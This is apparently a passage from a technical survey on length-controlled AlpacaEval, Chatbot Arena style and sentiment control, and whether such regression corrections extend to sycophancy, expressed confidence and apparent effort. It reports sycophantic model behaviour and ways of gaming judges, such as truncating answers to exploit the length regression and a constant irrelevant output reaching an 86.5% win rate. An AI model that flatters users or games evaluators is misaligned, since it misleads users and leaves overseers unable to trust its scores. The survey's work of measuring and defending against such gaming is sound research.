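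Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change the scores of earlier ones. With 120 models, the regression has 1,165 parameters and 96,600 judgements to estimate them from. The estimate of $\phi$ comes from variation among a single model's answers. If the judge favours the model more often on the instructions where it wrote more than the baseline, $\phi$ is positive.

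The correction itself is one step. If both answers have the same length, the length term is zero, and the length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains:

$$\mathrm{WR}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb E_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a chatbot has a model term of −0.2, which puts it slightly behind the baseline. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi$ is 1, so its length term is $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$. For simplicity, let the instruction term be zero. The raw and corrected win rates are then

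$$\sigma(-0.2+0.76)\approx 64\%\qquad\qquad\sigma(-0.2)\approx 45\%$$

The chatbot beats the baseline on the raw leaderboard but loses on the corrected one. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, the length term would rise only to 0.96 and the raw win rate to 68%. If they were one standard deviation shorter, the raw win rate would be 28%. The corrected win rate is 45% in every case.

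### The controlled direct effect

Dubois and colleagues take this step from causal inference. The choice of chatbot affects the judge's preference directly, through what the answer contains, and indirectly, because some chatbots write more than others and the judge favors longer answers. Length is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. The controlled direct effect is the effect the cause would still have if the mediator had the same value in every case.

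In *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, the country where people caught the disease affected the death rate partly through the age of those infected. Comparing China and Italy among people aged 50 to 59 holds age fixed and leaves the country's direct effect, which may differ by age group. Length-controlled AlpacaEval similarly holds the difference in length at zero.

*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* sets out two assumptions for a controlled direct effect: nothing outside the analysis influences both the cause and the outcome, and nothing outside it influences both the mediator and the outcome. AlpacaEval nearly guarantees the first, for the choice of chatbot and the verdict, because every chatbot answers the same 805 instructions. The second, for length and the verdict, is much less safe. A chatbot that knows more about a subject will probably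 write a longer and better answer. Part of the value of that knowledge then ends up in $\phi$, and setting the length term to zero removes it. The instruction term helps only a little, because it accounts for the difficulty of the instruction but not the content of the answer.

### Results

The correction made the benchmark much less sensitive to instructions about length. Dubois and colleagues asked six models for concise, ordinary and verbose answers.

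| Model | Raw win rate, concise → verbose | Length-controlled win rate, concise → verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 21.6 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 15.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 2.9 | 4.5 → 6.8 |

Length control reduced the normalised standard deviation of the win rate across the three prompts from 25% to 10%, but the effect varied by model. Mixtral's corrected score barely changed between prompts, while Claude 2.1's could still rise by two-thirds when it wrote more. Some of the remaining variation may be length bias that the regression missed, and some may reflect better answers, since asking for detail can improve a response.

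As expected, the correction raised the rankings of models that wrote short answers and lowered those of models that wrote long ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models trained on preferences wrote longer answers than the baseline and fell eight places. The correction changes win rates little when answers vary little in length. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports corrected and raw win rates within one or two points of each other, probably because the source text largely determines the length of a translation.

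Dubois and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. With length control, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of the increase gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, because its voters may also respond to surface features. Its operator, Arena, has added style terms to its own ranking regression.

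Rankings can correlate at 0.98 even if the judge is unreliable about single answers, because averaging over 805 instructions hides many individual mistakes. Zhao and colleagues, who used the length-controlled win rate as their main measure when testing DPO variants, cite 68.5% agreement between the judge and people. The judge's mistakes would matter more in training, where the chatbot learns from the score of each answer.

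### Attacks and alternative corrections

An entrant can exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the shortened answers nearly always lost and the others nearly always won, the regression attributed most of the losses to the length term. Setting that term to zero raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%.

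Length-controlled AlpacaEval therefore adds a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the model term accounts for poor performance first and the length term accounts for what is left. With the penalty, the manipulated answers scored 12.2%, still more than three times their raw win rate. The penalty had no perceptible effect on ordinary entries.

Users of the benchmark had proposed two simpler corrections. One, the length-balanced win rate, splits the instructions by whether the tested model wrote more or less than the baseline, then averages the two groups' win rates. If a model wins on 60% of the 700 instructions where it wrote more and 30% of the 105 where it wrote less, its raw win rate is 56%, but its length-balanced win rate is 45%.

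The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Unlike SimPO's normalisation, it adjusts a model's overall score once. The result no longer behaves like a win rate, since two models' scores against each other may not add up to 100%.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
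|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The raw sensitivity is 26% here and 25% in the text of the same paper. Truncation works so well against the length-balanced win rate because a few good answers can make up one of the two groups and count for half the score. The length-normalised win rate is least affected by truncation and does fairly well on the other measures. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because it estimates a defined quantity and its output can still be interpreted as a win rate.

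*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still ranks models by length-controlled win rate. The paper re-examined published rankings with three judges. Surprisingly, Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B under all three judges and every form of length control the paper tried, although it wrote longer answers. In another comparison, the order of the models after length control depended on the judge and the method.

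The regression does not protect against tricks unrelated to length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a program that returned the same irrelevant text to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Anything that raises the judge's preference for a model's outputs but is unrelated to length or difficulty is counted in the model term as if it were quality.

### How much of length is information

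Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects the win rate mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide an answer's quality $Q$ into two parts:

$$Q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;D(y\mid x)+H(y\mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, covers traits such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. If this decomposition is right, setting the length term to zero removes part of the quality along with the bias.

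In one test, pasting together three copies of each GPT-4 Turbo answer tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was not rewarding length alone. Asking for more detail, however, raised both information mass and the win rate.

Twenty-five people who worked with language models then compared answers. The table covers three models with three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asks for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

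| Model and prompt | People | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 | 29.56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 | 56.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 | 58.88 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.67 | 11.10 | 25.73 | 7.24 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.12 | 50.80 | 38.62 | 41.99 |
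| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.48 | 56.50 | 42.59 | 51.63 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.24 | 13.20 | 31.03 | 8.56 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.52 | 42.70 | 38.50 | 39.97 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.61 | 48.87 | 40.62 | 43.18 |

In all nine rows, the raw win rate is closer to the verdicts in the "People" column than the length-controlled win rate is. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. But people judged answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled win rate estimates the result for answers of equal length. People may also have a length bias, in which case a good correction should produce win rates that differ from their verdicts.

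The last column reports a fairer test. It comes from AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark with five reference answers to each instruction, all written by GPT-4 Turbo. Each reference falls in a different length range, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and the benchmark compares each tested answer with the reference in the same range. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* points out that one could in principle measure a controlled direct effect by experiment, and this comparison is close to that kind of experiment. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on these matched pairs stayed within 1.2 points of people's in every row.

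The regression does better against this column, though not well. For detailed answers, it comes within four points of people's verdicts. It underrates the enhanced answers by 3 to 10 points, as one would expect if it removed some of the value of information. It overrates the concise answers by about 6 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 18 for Llama 3 and 22 for Qwen.

Not all of those gaps are errors, because AdapAlpaca shortens the reference to match a concise answer, whereas the regression is meant to predict how the model would do if its answers were as long as the original baseline's. As with the age groups, the effect may differ from one shared length to another, but the regression has no term for this because it uses only the difference in length. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that shortening or expanding an answer to match lengths may change its meaning or quality.

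They also found a problem with very long answers. They told GPT-4 Turbo to write within particular length ranges. When answers averaged between 146 and 708 words, raw win rates ranged from 20.7% to 71.2%, but length-controlled win rates ranged only from 43.8% to 54.3%. When answers averaged 913 words, the raw win rate was still 67.0%, but the length-controlled win rate dropped to 36.2%. The baseline's answers average 364 words, so nearly all of these longest answers were probably much longer than the baseline's. The regression would then have had few examples near a length difference of zero and would have had to extrapolate.

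The regression has the same limitation as a length penalty, because verdicts and lengths alone don't reveal how much of $\phi$ is bias. An independent measure of quality would help. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model judges favour their own outputs by having nine models score 5,364 answers that people had also rated. They included the human ratings in their regression because a judge could have scored its own answers higher simply because they were better. The same approach could help with length if the human raters did not favour long answers themselves.

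Dubois and colleagues state that their method assumes the benchmark's users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. That assumption is reasonable for someone worried about padding, but less so for someone who wants to know which chatbot gives fuller answers.

### Extending the regression to other biases

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction only on length, but they claim that the same approach can handle other biases if each becomes an additional feature in the regression. They mention a judge's preference for lists and for its own outputs. In the notation used here, the extended regression would be

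$$P(y_m\succ y_b\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\text{model}+\text{length}+\text{instruction}+\kappa\,\big[c(y_m)-c(y_b)\big]\Big)$$

where $c$ is a measure of the other trait and $\kappa$ is the judge's response to it. Setting both the length term and the new term to zero would give the predicted preference between answers that are equal in length and in $c$. The corrected score would keep its two basic properties, because the new term changes sign when the answers swap places and is zero when they are identical.

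*Skewed Score* (2025) develops a broader Bayesian regression framework that can include several biases of an automatic grader at once. Dubois and colleagues also encourage researchers to try their adjustment when training chatbots on preferences. In either use, the regression requires both a length and a value of $c$ for every answer.

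## The case that the method does not transfer

The strongest argument against using length corrections for agreement, expressed confidence or apparent effort is that none of these traits has a measure as good as the token count. A program can supply every number or label that a length correction needs. Some of the difficulty would remain even with better measures.

Six properties make the token count useful:

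1. It is exact, whoever runs the program.
2. It depends on the answer alone, not on the prompt or the reader.
3. It has one accepted definition. Tokens, words and characters are different units, but an answer that is much longer in one is longer in the others.
4. It has a neutral value. If two answers are equally long, length cannot decide which one wins.
5. A researcher can change it while holding correctness fixed, by adding or cutting explanation.
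6. A model can lower it only by writing less.

| Property | Length | Agreement | Expressed confidence | Apparent effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | Only for short, checkable answers | Only for a stated number or level | No |
| Depends on the answer alone | Yes | No, the user's stance matters too | Yes, but the facts determine whether it is a fault | Partly, since the same steps look more laborious on an easy task |
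| One accepted definition | Nearly | No | No | No |
| Neutral value | Equal length | None when two answers take opposite sides | Depends on how likely the answer is to be right | None without a unit |
| Can change while correctness stays fixed | Often | On factual questions, by changing the user's claim | Yes | Probably, but length tends to change too |
| A model can lower the measure only by reducing the trait | Yes | No | No | No |

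Length comes closest to the ideal in mathematics, where an answer can be brief or wordy without becoming less correct. For each of a set of grade-school problems from GSM8K, Fein and colleagues had a language model write a correct answer and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. The model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or expanded. An older reward model preferred the correct answer more often when it was expanded, and several newer ones preferred it less often.

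### Agreement depends on the user

Shapira and colleagues write agreement as $A(x,y)$, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the prompt $x$ as well as the answer $y$. A user may state a stance, imply it through the wording of a question or reveal it over several messages. The same answer can therefore match one user's stance and contradict another's.

Agreement in this sense has nothing to do with truth. To measure sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues average it over prompts that convey a false stance:

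$$S(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]$$

To use this formula, someone has to judge what each user believes, which can be hard. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labelled 48 interactions. They judged separately whether the user had given a cue, whether the answer had shifted towards it and whether the shift had made the answer worse. They agreed least about the cue, which was the judgement about the user. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the shift and 0.72 for the damage. The sample was small, and two of the annotators had co-written the paper.

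When the user is right, agreement does no harm, and on a factual question it is a sign of a correct answer. This makes the bias hard to estimate. Suppose a reward model gives correct answers $q$ more than wrong ones, and gives answers that agree with the user a further, unearned $b$. Each prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, and users back the correct one in a share $p$ of prompts. The average lead of agreeing answers over disagreeing ones is then

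$$p\,(q+b)+(1-p)(b-q)=b+(2p-1)\,q$$

With $q=1$, $b=0.4$ and users who are right 80% of the time, the lead is 1.0, so subtracting all of it would remove two and a half times the actual bias. If users were right half the time, the lead would be 0.4, which equals the bias. The estimate therefore depends on how often the users in the data were right, which is not a property of the reward model.

On factual questions, a researcher can get around this by keeping both answers fixed and changing the user's claim. The correct answer leads by $q+b$ when the user backs it and by $q-b$ when the user backs the wrong one, so half the difference between the two leads is $b$, the bonus for agreement. The calculation must use leads rather than raw scores, because Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. It also assumes that the bonus is the same whether or not the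 user is right, and if the two bonuses differ, it gives only their average.

### Several measures of sycophancy

Most measures of sycophancy on factual questions are flip rates, which record how often a model changes its answer after a user gives an opinion. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put some 42,000 questions to 14 models, with no opinion, a correct one or an incorrect one. They define the sycophancy rate as

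$$\frac{|CI^-|}{|CC^-|+|CI^-|}$$

Here $CI^-$ is the set of questions that a model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user suggests a wrong answer, and $CC^-$ is the set that it answers correctly both times. A separate correction rate measures how often a correct suggestion fixes a wrong answer. A single flip rate would combine these improvements with the failures in $CI^-$.

The wording of the user's opinion also affects the result. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" think the answer is, a wrong suggestion lowered average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. The next most harmful wording, which attributed the suggestion to an expert, lowered it by 0.16. A tester who chose different wordings could therefore get a quite different flip rate.

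Measuring a flip rate also requires a correct answer, which requests for personal advice often lack. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy more broadly, as excessive preservation of the user's face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Its framework, ELEPHANT, covers five behaviours: validating the user's feelings, endorsing the user's conduct, using indirect language, suggesting indirect action and accepting the user's framing. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a later version has four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral.

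None of these behaviours has a clear neutral value. On open-ended requests for advice, language models validated the user's feelings in 76% of answers and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 22% and 60% for people. Cheng and colleagues, who made this comparison, do not treat the human answers as ground truth. A correction would need a target, and zero is a poor one if ordinary human advice accepts the user's framing more often than not.

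Model rankings also change with the measure. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini-1.5-Flash the least sycophantic of their eight models, whereas SycEval, a benchmark of mathematics and medical questions, had ranked it the most sycophantic of the models tested.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) is based on people's impressions of chatbots. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations and rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. These were related but not interchangeable, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62 in one sample and between 0.44 and 0.58 in another. People trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. A correction based on the total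 score would penalise all three together.

Agreement can fall as a response becomes more flattering. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used responses built at seven levels of sycophancy and had a language model rate each on several attributes from 0 to 4. Overt flattery rose by about 0.83 per level and reached the top of the scale. Conformity with the user's beliefs rose from 0.32 to a peak of 1.68 at the fifth level, then dropped to 0.96 at the two most sycophantic levels.

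### The same answers under different measures

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier benchmarks against its own. In the new benchmark, a language-model judge reads a ten-turn conversation and scores it separately for sycophancy and for how well the replies acknowledge what the user has shared.

SycEval challenges a model's answer and counts any change in correctness as sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues ran it on 400 questions, then had two language models grade the same answers. GPT-4o flagged 93 cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, with only 29 in common. The two graders gave the same verdict on 81% of the questions, but since most cases were unflagged, they would have agreed on 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, works out at

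$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.8125-0.714}{1-0.714}\approx 0.34$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Pulipaka and colleagues put the gap down mainly to the graders' abilities, so a better grader might narrow it. However, these were questions with reference answers, where grading should be easiest.

SYCON Bench counts how often a model changes sides under repeated pushback. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its method to 55 conversations in which the user supplied valid new evidence partway through, so the model could be right to change sides. The method recorded a change in 25 of them. Their own judge found no fault in 14 of those 25, and it found sycophancy in nine other conversations where the model never changed sides. SYCON's developers did not design the method for such conversations, but a chatbot's real users will sometimes have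 good evidence.

To test ELEPHANT's scorers, the researchers wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other simply endorsed the user. The validation scorer flagged 100% of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The framing scorer did better, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when the researchers had a model write correct replies in five other styles and tones, the framing scorer flagged between 70% and 96% of them.

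Pulipaka and colleagues have an interest in showing that older benchmarks fall short, and they acknowledge that their own judge's scores are not ground truth. The paired replies are the most convincing part of the comparison because the researchers controlled which replies were sycophantic, so they did not need a judge to decide.

### How well raters agree

Several other papers report how closely people agree with one another, or with a language-model judge, about sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) rechecks ELEPHANT's judge of moral endorsement. *PersistBench* (2026) covers sycophancy that arises from a chatbot's stored memories of a user, and *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. In the table, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

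| What raters judged | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each ELEPHANT behaviour, yes or no (Cheng and colleagues) | Fleiss' kappa at least 0.63 | Cohen's kappa at least 0.65 |
| Moral endorsement, yes or no (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*) | 75.2% of labels | Cohen's kappa 0.63 |
| Severity of sycophancy in a conversation (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Weighted kappa 0.60 | Weighted kappa 0.75, or 0.63 on held-out data |
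| Severity of sycophancy in a response (*PersistBench*) | Not given | Weighted kappa 0.73, with 54% exact matches |
| Whether an answer was sycophantic (*Talked Out of the Truth*) | Fleiss' kappa 0.87 | Cohen's kappa 0.90 to 0.93 |
| What kind of drift occurred (*Talked Out of the Truth*) | Cohen's kappa 0.35 to 0.46 | Cohen's kappa 0.28 to 0.48 |

Agreement on a token count would be 1 in every cell. Agreement about sycophancy ranges from nearly perfect to fair, and tends to be worse when raters have to judge how much sycophancy there is or what kind. Cheng and colleagues' annotators reached their level of agreement only after discussing their disagreements in a pilot round.

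*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also reports that a judge can agree with people more closely than people agree with one another, and includes a calculation that could explain why. If a model labels a yes-or-no feature correctly 93% of the time and each person does so 84% of the time, the model and a person agree on about 79% of cases, while two people agree on about 73%. The model would then agree more often because it is the more accurate rater. But the calculation assumes that the model and the people make mistakes independently, and a judge that learned from human preferences may be lenient towards the same flattery as people are.

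Model judges can miss a lot of sycophancy. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested language models as tutors. Its two model judges gave different verdicts on 530 cases, and the researchers decided that 520 of these were sycophantic. They also reviewed 100 cases on which the judges had agreed, and changed ten verdicts from a pass to sycophancy. How much such errors harm a correction depends on how large they are and what they correlate with.

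### Confidence is a fault only when the answer may be wrong

Expressed confidence depends less on the user than agreement does, but whether it is a fault depends on whether the answer is right. Fein and colleagues set out the ranking that a reward model should follow if it can tell right answers from wrong ones:

$$r(C)\;\ge\; r(C+U)\;\ge\; r(I+U)\;\ge\; r(I)$$

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested instead scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge.

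A flat penalty cannot produce the full ranking. If hedging lowers an answer's measured confidence by $\delta$ and the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ per unit of confidence, hedging raises the answer's reward by $\lambda\delta$ whether the answer is right or wrong. At best, the penalty stops hedging from affecting the reward. That would be an improvement, but making confidence track correctness requires knowing which answers are correct.

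Fein and colleagues inserted the hedges themselves, so they did not have to measure confidence, but correcting ordinary answers requires measuring it. One option is to have a program count words from a hedging lexicon, such as "perhaps" and "might". The count is exact, but it does not reliably measure confidence. It would include the "might" in "military might" and miss the doubt in "some historians would put it a century later". It also would not distinguish an answer that hedges its main claim from one that hedges only a minor detail.

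Another option is an assertiveness model, trained on people's ratings to estimate how certain a text sounds. It can take whole sentences into account, but any disagreement among the raters limits its accuracy. Raters may also hear good answers as more assertive, a possibility Hosking and colleagues could not rule out. Correcting for assertiveness would then remove some of the reward for quality.

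Measures of confidence and sycophancy also overlap. ELEPHANT treats hedging as a sign of sycophancy because hedging avoids imposing on the user, so "you might consider" makes an answer score as both less confident and more sycophantic. Penalizing the indirect language that ELEPHANT measures would reward the assertive tone that a correction for confidence is meant to discourage.

### Apparent effort has no unit

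An answer might seem to have taken a lot of effort because it shows many steps, cites many sources, mentions that the writer checked the figures or runs long. Nobody has established how to combine these signs, and there appears to be no standard measure of apparent effort in chatbot answers, so there are no reliability figures to compare. The nearest items in the sycophancy scales concern eagerness. Rehani and colleagues ask whether the chatbot "appeared eager to please", which concerns its attitude towards the user, not how much work went into the answer.

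Length is one sign of effort, so a correction for length may already remove part of the bias towards apparent effort, which makes the rest harder to define. One 300-word answer might list six brief checks, while another explains a single check in detail. Which looks like more work probably depends on the reader and on how hard the question seems. Apparent effort has no unit, so there is no point at which two answers show equal effort, and no value for a regression to hold fixed.

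### A lower score without less of the trait

Training against a token count can still have side effects. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested shortened their model's answers but also made the model overconfident. The same training without the penalty did not cause overconfidence.

A model can lower its sycophancy scores in ways that do not help the user. Pulipaka and colleagues told a model to write without sympathy or hedging, to use only imperatives and to challenge the user's premise wherever possible. On 200 prompts, ELEPHANT's scorers flagged 2.5% of the replies for validation, none for indirectness and 19% for framing, which is close to the best possible result. Yet 56.5% of the replies failed the FIGS test of whether they acknowledged what the user had shared. One user was grieving a sudden death in the family and had come across evidence of an affair, and the model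 replied with a list of orders.

An instruction simply to put accuracy first had a similar effect. Sycophancy fell in all eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, and failures to acknowledge the user rose in all eight. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while the rate of failing to acknowledge the user rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of this increase in the four models tested with it, although the researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules. These experiments used instructions rather than training, which would optimize more strongly for high scores. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge as a reward for that reason.

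### What a program can read cheaply

One reply to the case against transfer is that explicit agreement and stated confidence can be measured simply. If the user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a program can check whether the model says Sydney too. Seo and colleagues graded all their answers by string matching, without a language-model judge. A developer can also ask a model to end each answer with a probability, or with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, which a program can read as easily as it counts tokens.

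The reply succeeds in a limited set of cases. When a question has one short, known answer and the user has proposed an answer, a program can identify the user's stance, compare the model's answer with it and check both against the truth. To make this possible, Seo and colleagues chose questions that can be answered in a word or phrase, without reasoning or outside context. Even so, their rule accepts any response that contains the correct string, so when the correct answer is Canberra, it would accept "It isn't Canberra, it's Sydney."

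Longer answers are harder to grade. Pulipaka and colleagues examined 20 SycEval flags that their own judge had rejected. In 11 of them, the grader had marked a sound answer wrong because its wording or format differed from the reference. Their judge also flagged 37 exchanges that SycEval had passed under the Gemini grader. In these, the model reached the right conclusion but flattered the user, hedged or accepted a false premise along the way. Matching only the final answer would miss these problems. It would also miss agreement with a stance the user only implied, and agreement on advice, where there may be no final answer to match.

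An easily obtained label for a related property may be a poor substitute for measuring the property itself. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had a Gemini model grade 8,830 responses from Gemini models. The grader's labels for whether a response refused the user's request explained only 29% of the variance in its sycophancy scores. Keough's human check is weak, since he was one of the five raters and three were family members, but the 29% figure compares only the grader's own scores and doesn't use the human ratings.

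A stated probability does not capture how confident an answer sounds. An answer can give a probability of 60% but argue for its conclusion as if it were certain, and a reader may respond more to the argument than to the number. If a correction applied only to the number, training could lower the number without changing the tone.

Apparent effort has no equivalent of a stated answer or probability. A developer can count the reasoning tokens a model used or the sources it opened, but these counts measure work that the user may never see. A program could also search answers for remarks such as "I checked this twice", but a model can write that without checking anything.

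## The case for judged scores as covariates

A regression adjustment needs a number for each answer, but the number doesn't have to be a count. A language model can rate how confident or agreeable an answer is, and the regression can use that score in place of length. The scores will contain errors, but a leaderboard averages over hundreds or thousands of answers, so one might expect random errors to cancel out. Even a rough adjustment for a real bias could be better than none. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of answers from anonymous chatbots, has adjusted its ranking for tone in this way. A reward model from September 2026 consists entirely of judged scores.

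### Length and formatting in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began with traits that a program can count. In 2024 its operator was the research group LMSYS, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the ranking: the number of tokens in each answer, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for formatting. The chance that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's becomes

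$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big)\qquad z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, $f_k$ is the count of feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly voters respond to it. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the total count, so before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

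Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. Between equally strong models, a lead of one normalised unit in length gives an answer a 56% chance of winning. Several models changed places:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for markdown | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
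| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

How far a correction moves a model depends on a feature's coefficient and on how much the model's answers differ from its opponents' in that feature. This may be why Claude 3 Opus gained more from the markdown correction than from the length correction, even though voters responded more strongly to length.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and may miss confounders, such as a written-out chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The group hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two effects. It also suggested that future features need not be counts and that a model could extract them automatically.

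### A language model's label for tone

Chen, Chiang and colleagues took up that suggestion in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the tone of the chatbot's replies in each conversation on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They also counted emojis. The table gives the coefficients from both corrections, with and without the features a program can count most easily.

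| Feature | Style control | Markdown only | Sentiment control | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive | – | – | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | – | – | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | – | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |
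| Negative | – | – | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | – | – | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an expressive style, fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The judged label also showed that voters favoured positive replies over neutral ones, an effect the emoji count did not capture. Emojis can be counted exactly, but their coefficient was almost zero.

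The coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. When the regression leaves out length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone is almost 50% larger, so cheerful answers probably tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out. If the regression omits a trait or measures it badly, that trait's effect can show up in the coefficients of related traits.

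Chen and colleagues also report how often each tone beat each other tone, without adjusting for anything else. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers explain this by saying that some users had asked the chatbot to mock them. If so, voters' response to the tone depended on the request, and one coefficient per tone cannot represent that.

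This matters more for agreement, which always depends on the user. The prompt for the tone label tells Gemini to ignore the user's messages, which makes labelling easier but prevents it from comparing the user with the chatbot, as measuring agreement requires. Chen and colleagues repeat the warning about unobserved confounders. They don't report how often Gemini's labels match people's.

The site still uses regression terms to correct for bias. Arena, as the operator is now called, released its ranking software as open source in February 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two more terms to the regression that May, after the site began turning some ordinary chats into votes between two models. One term corrects for an advantage held by the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the organisation whose model wrote the earlier replies.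 A program can read both the answer's position and the model's organisation from the chat record. The changelog lists no change to style or sentiment control between May and early October 2026.

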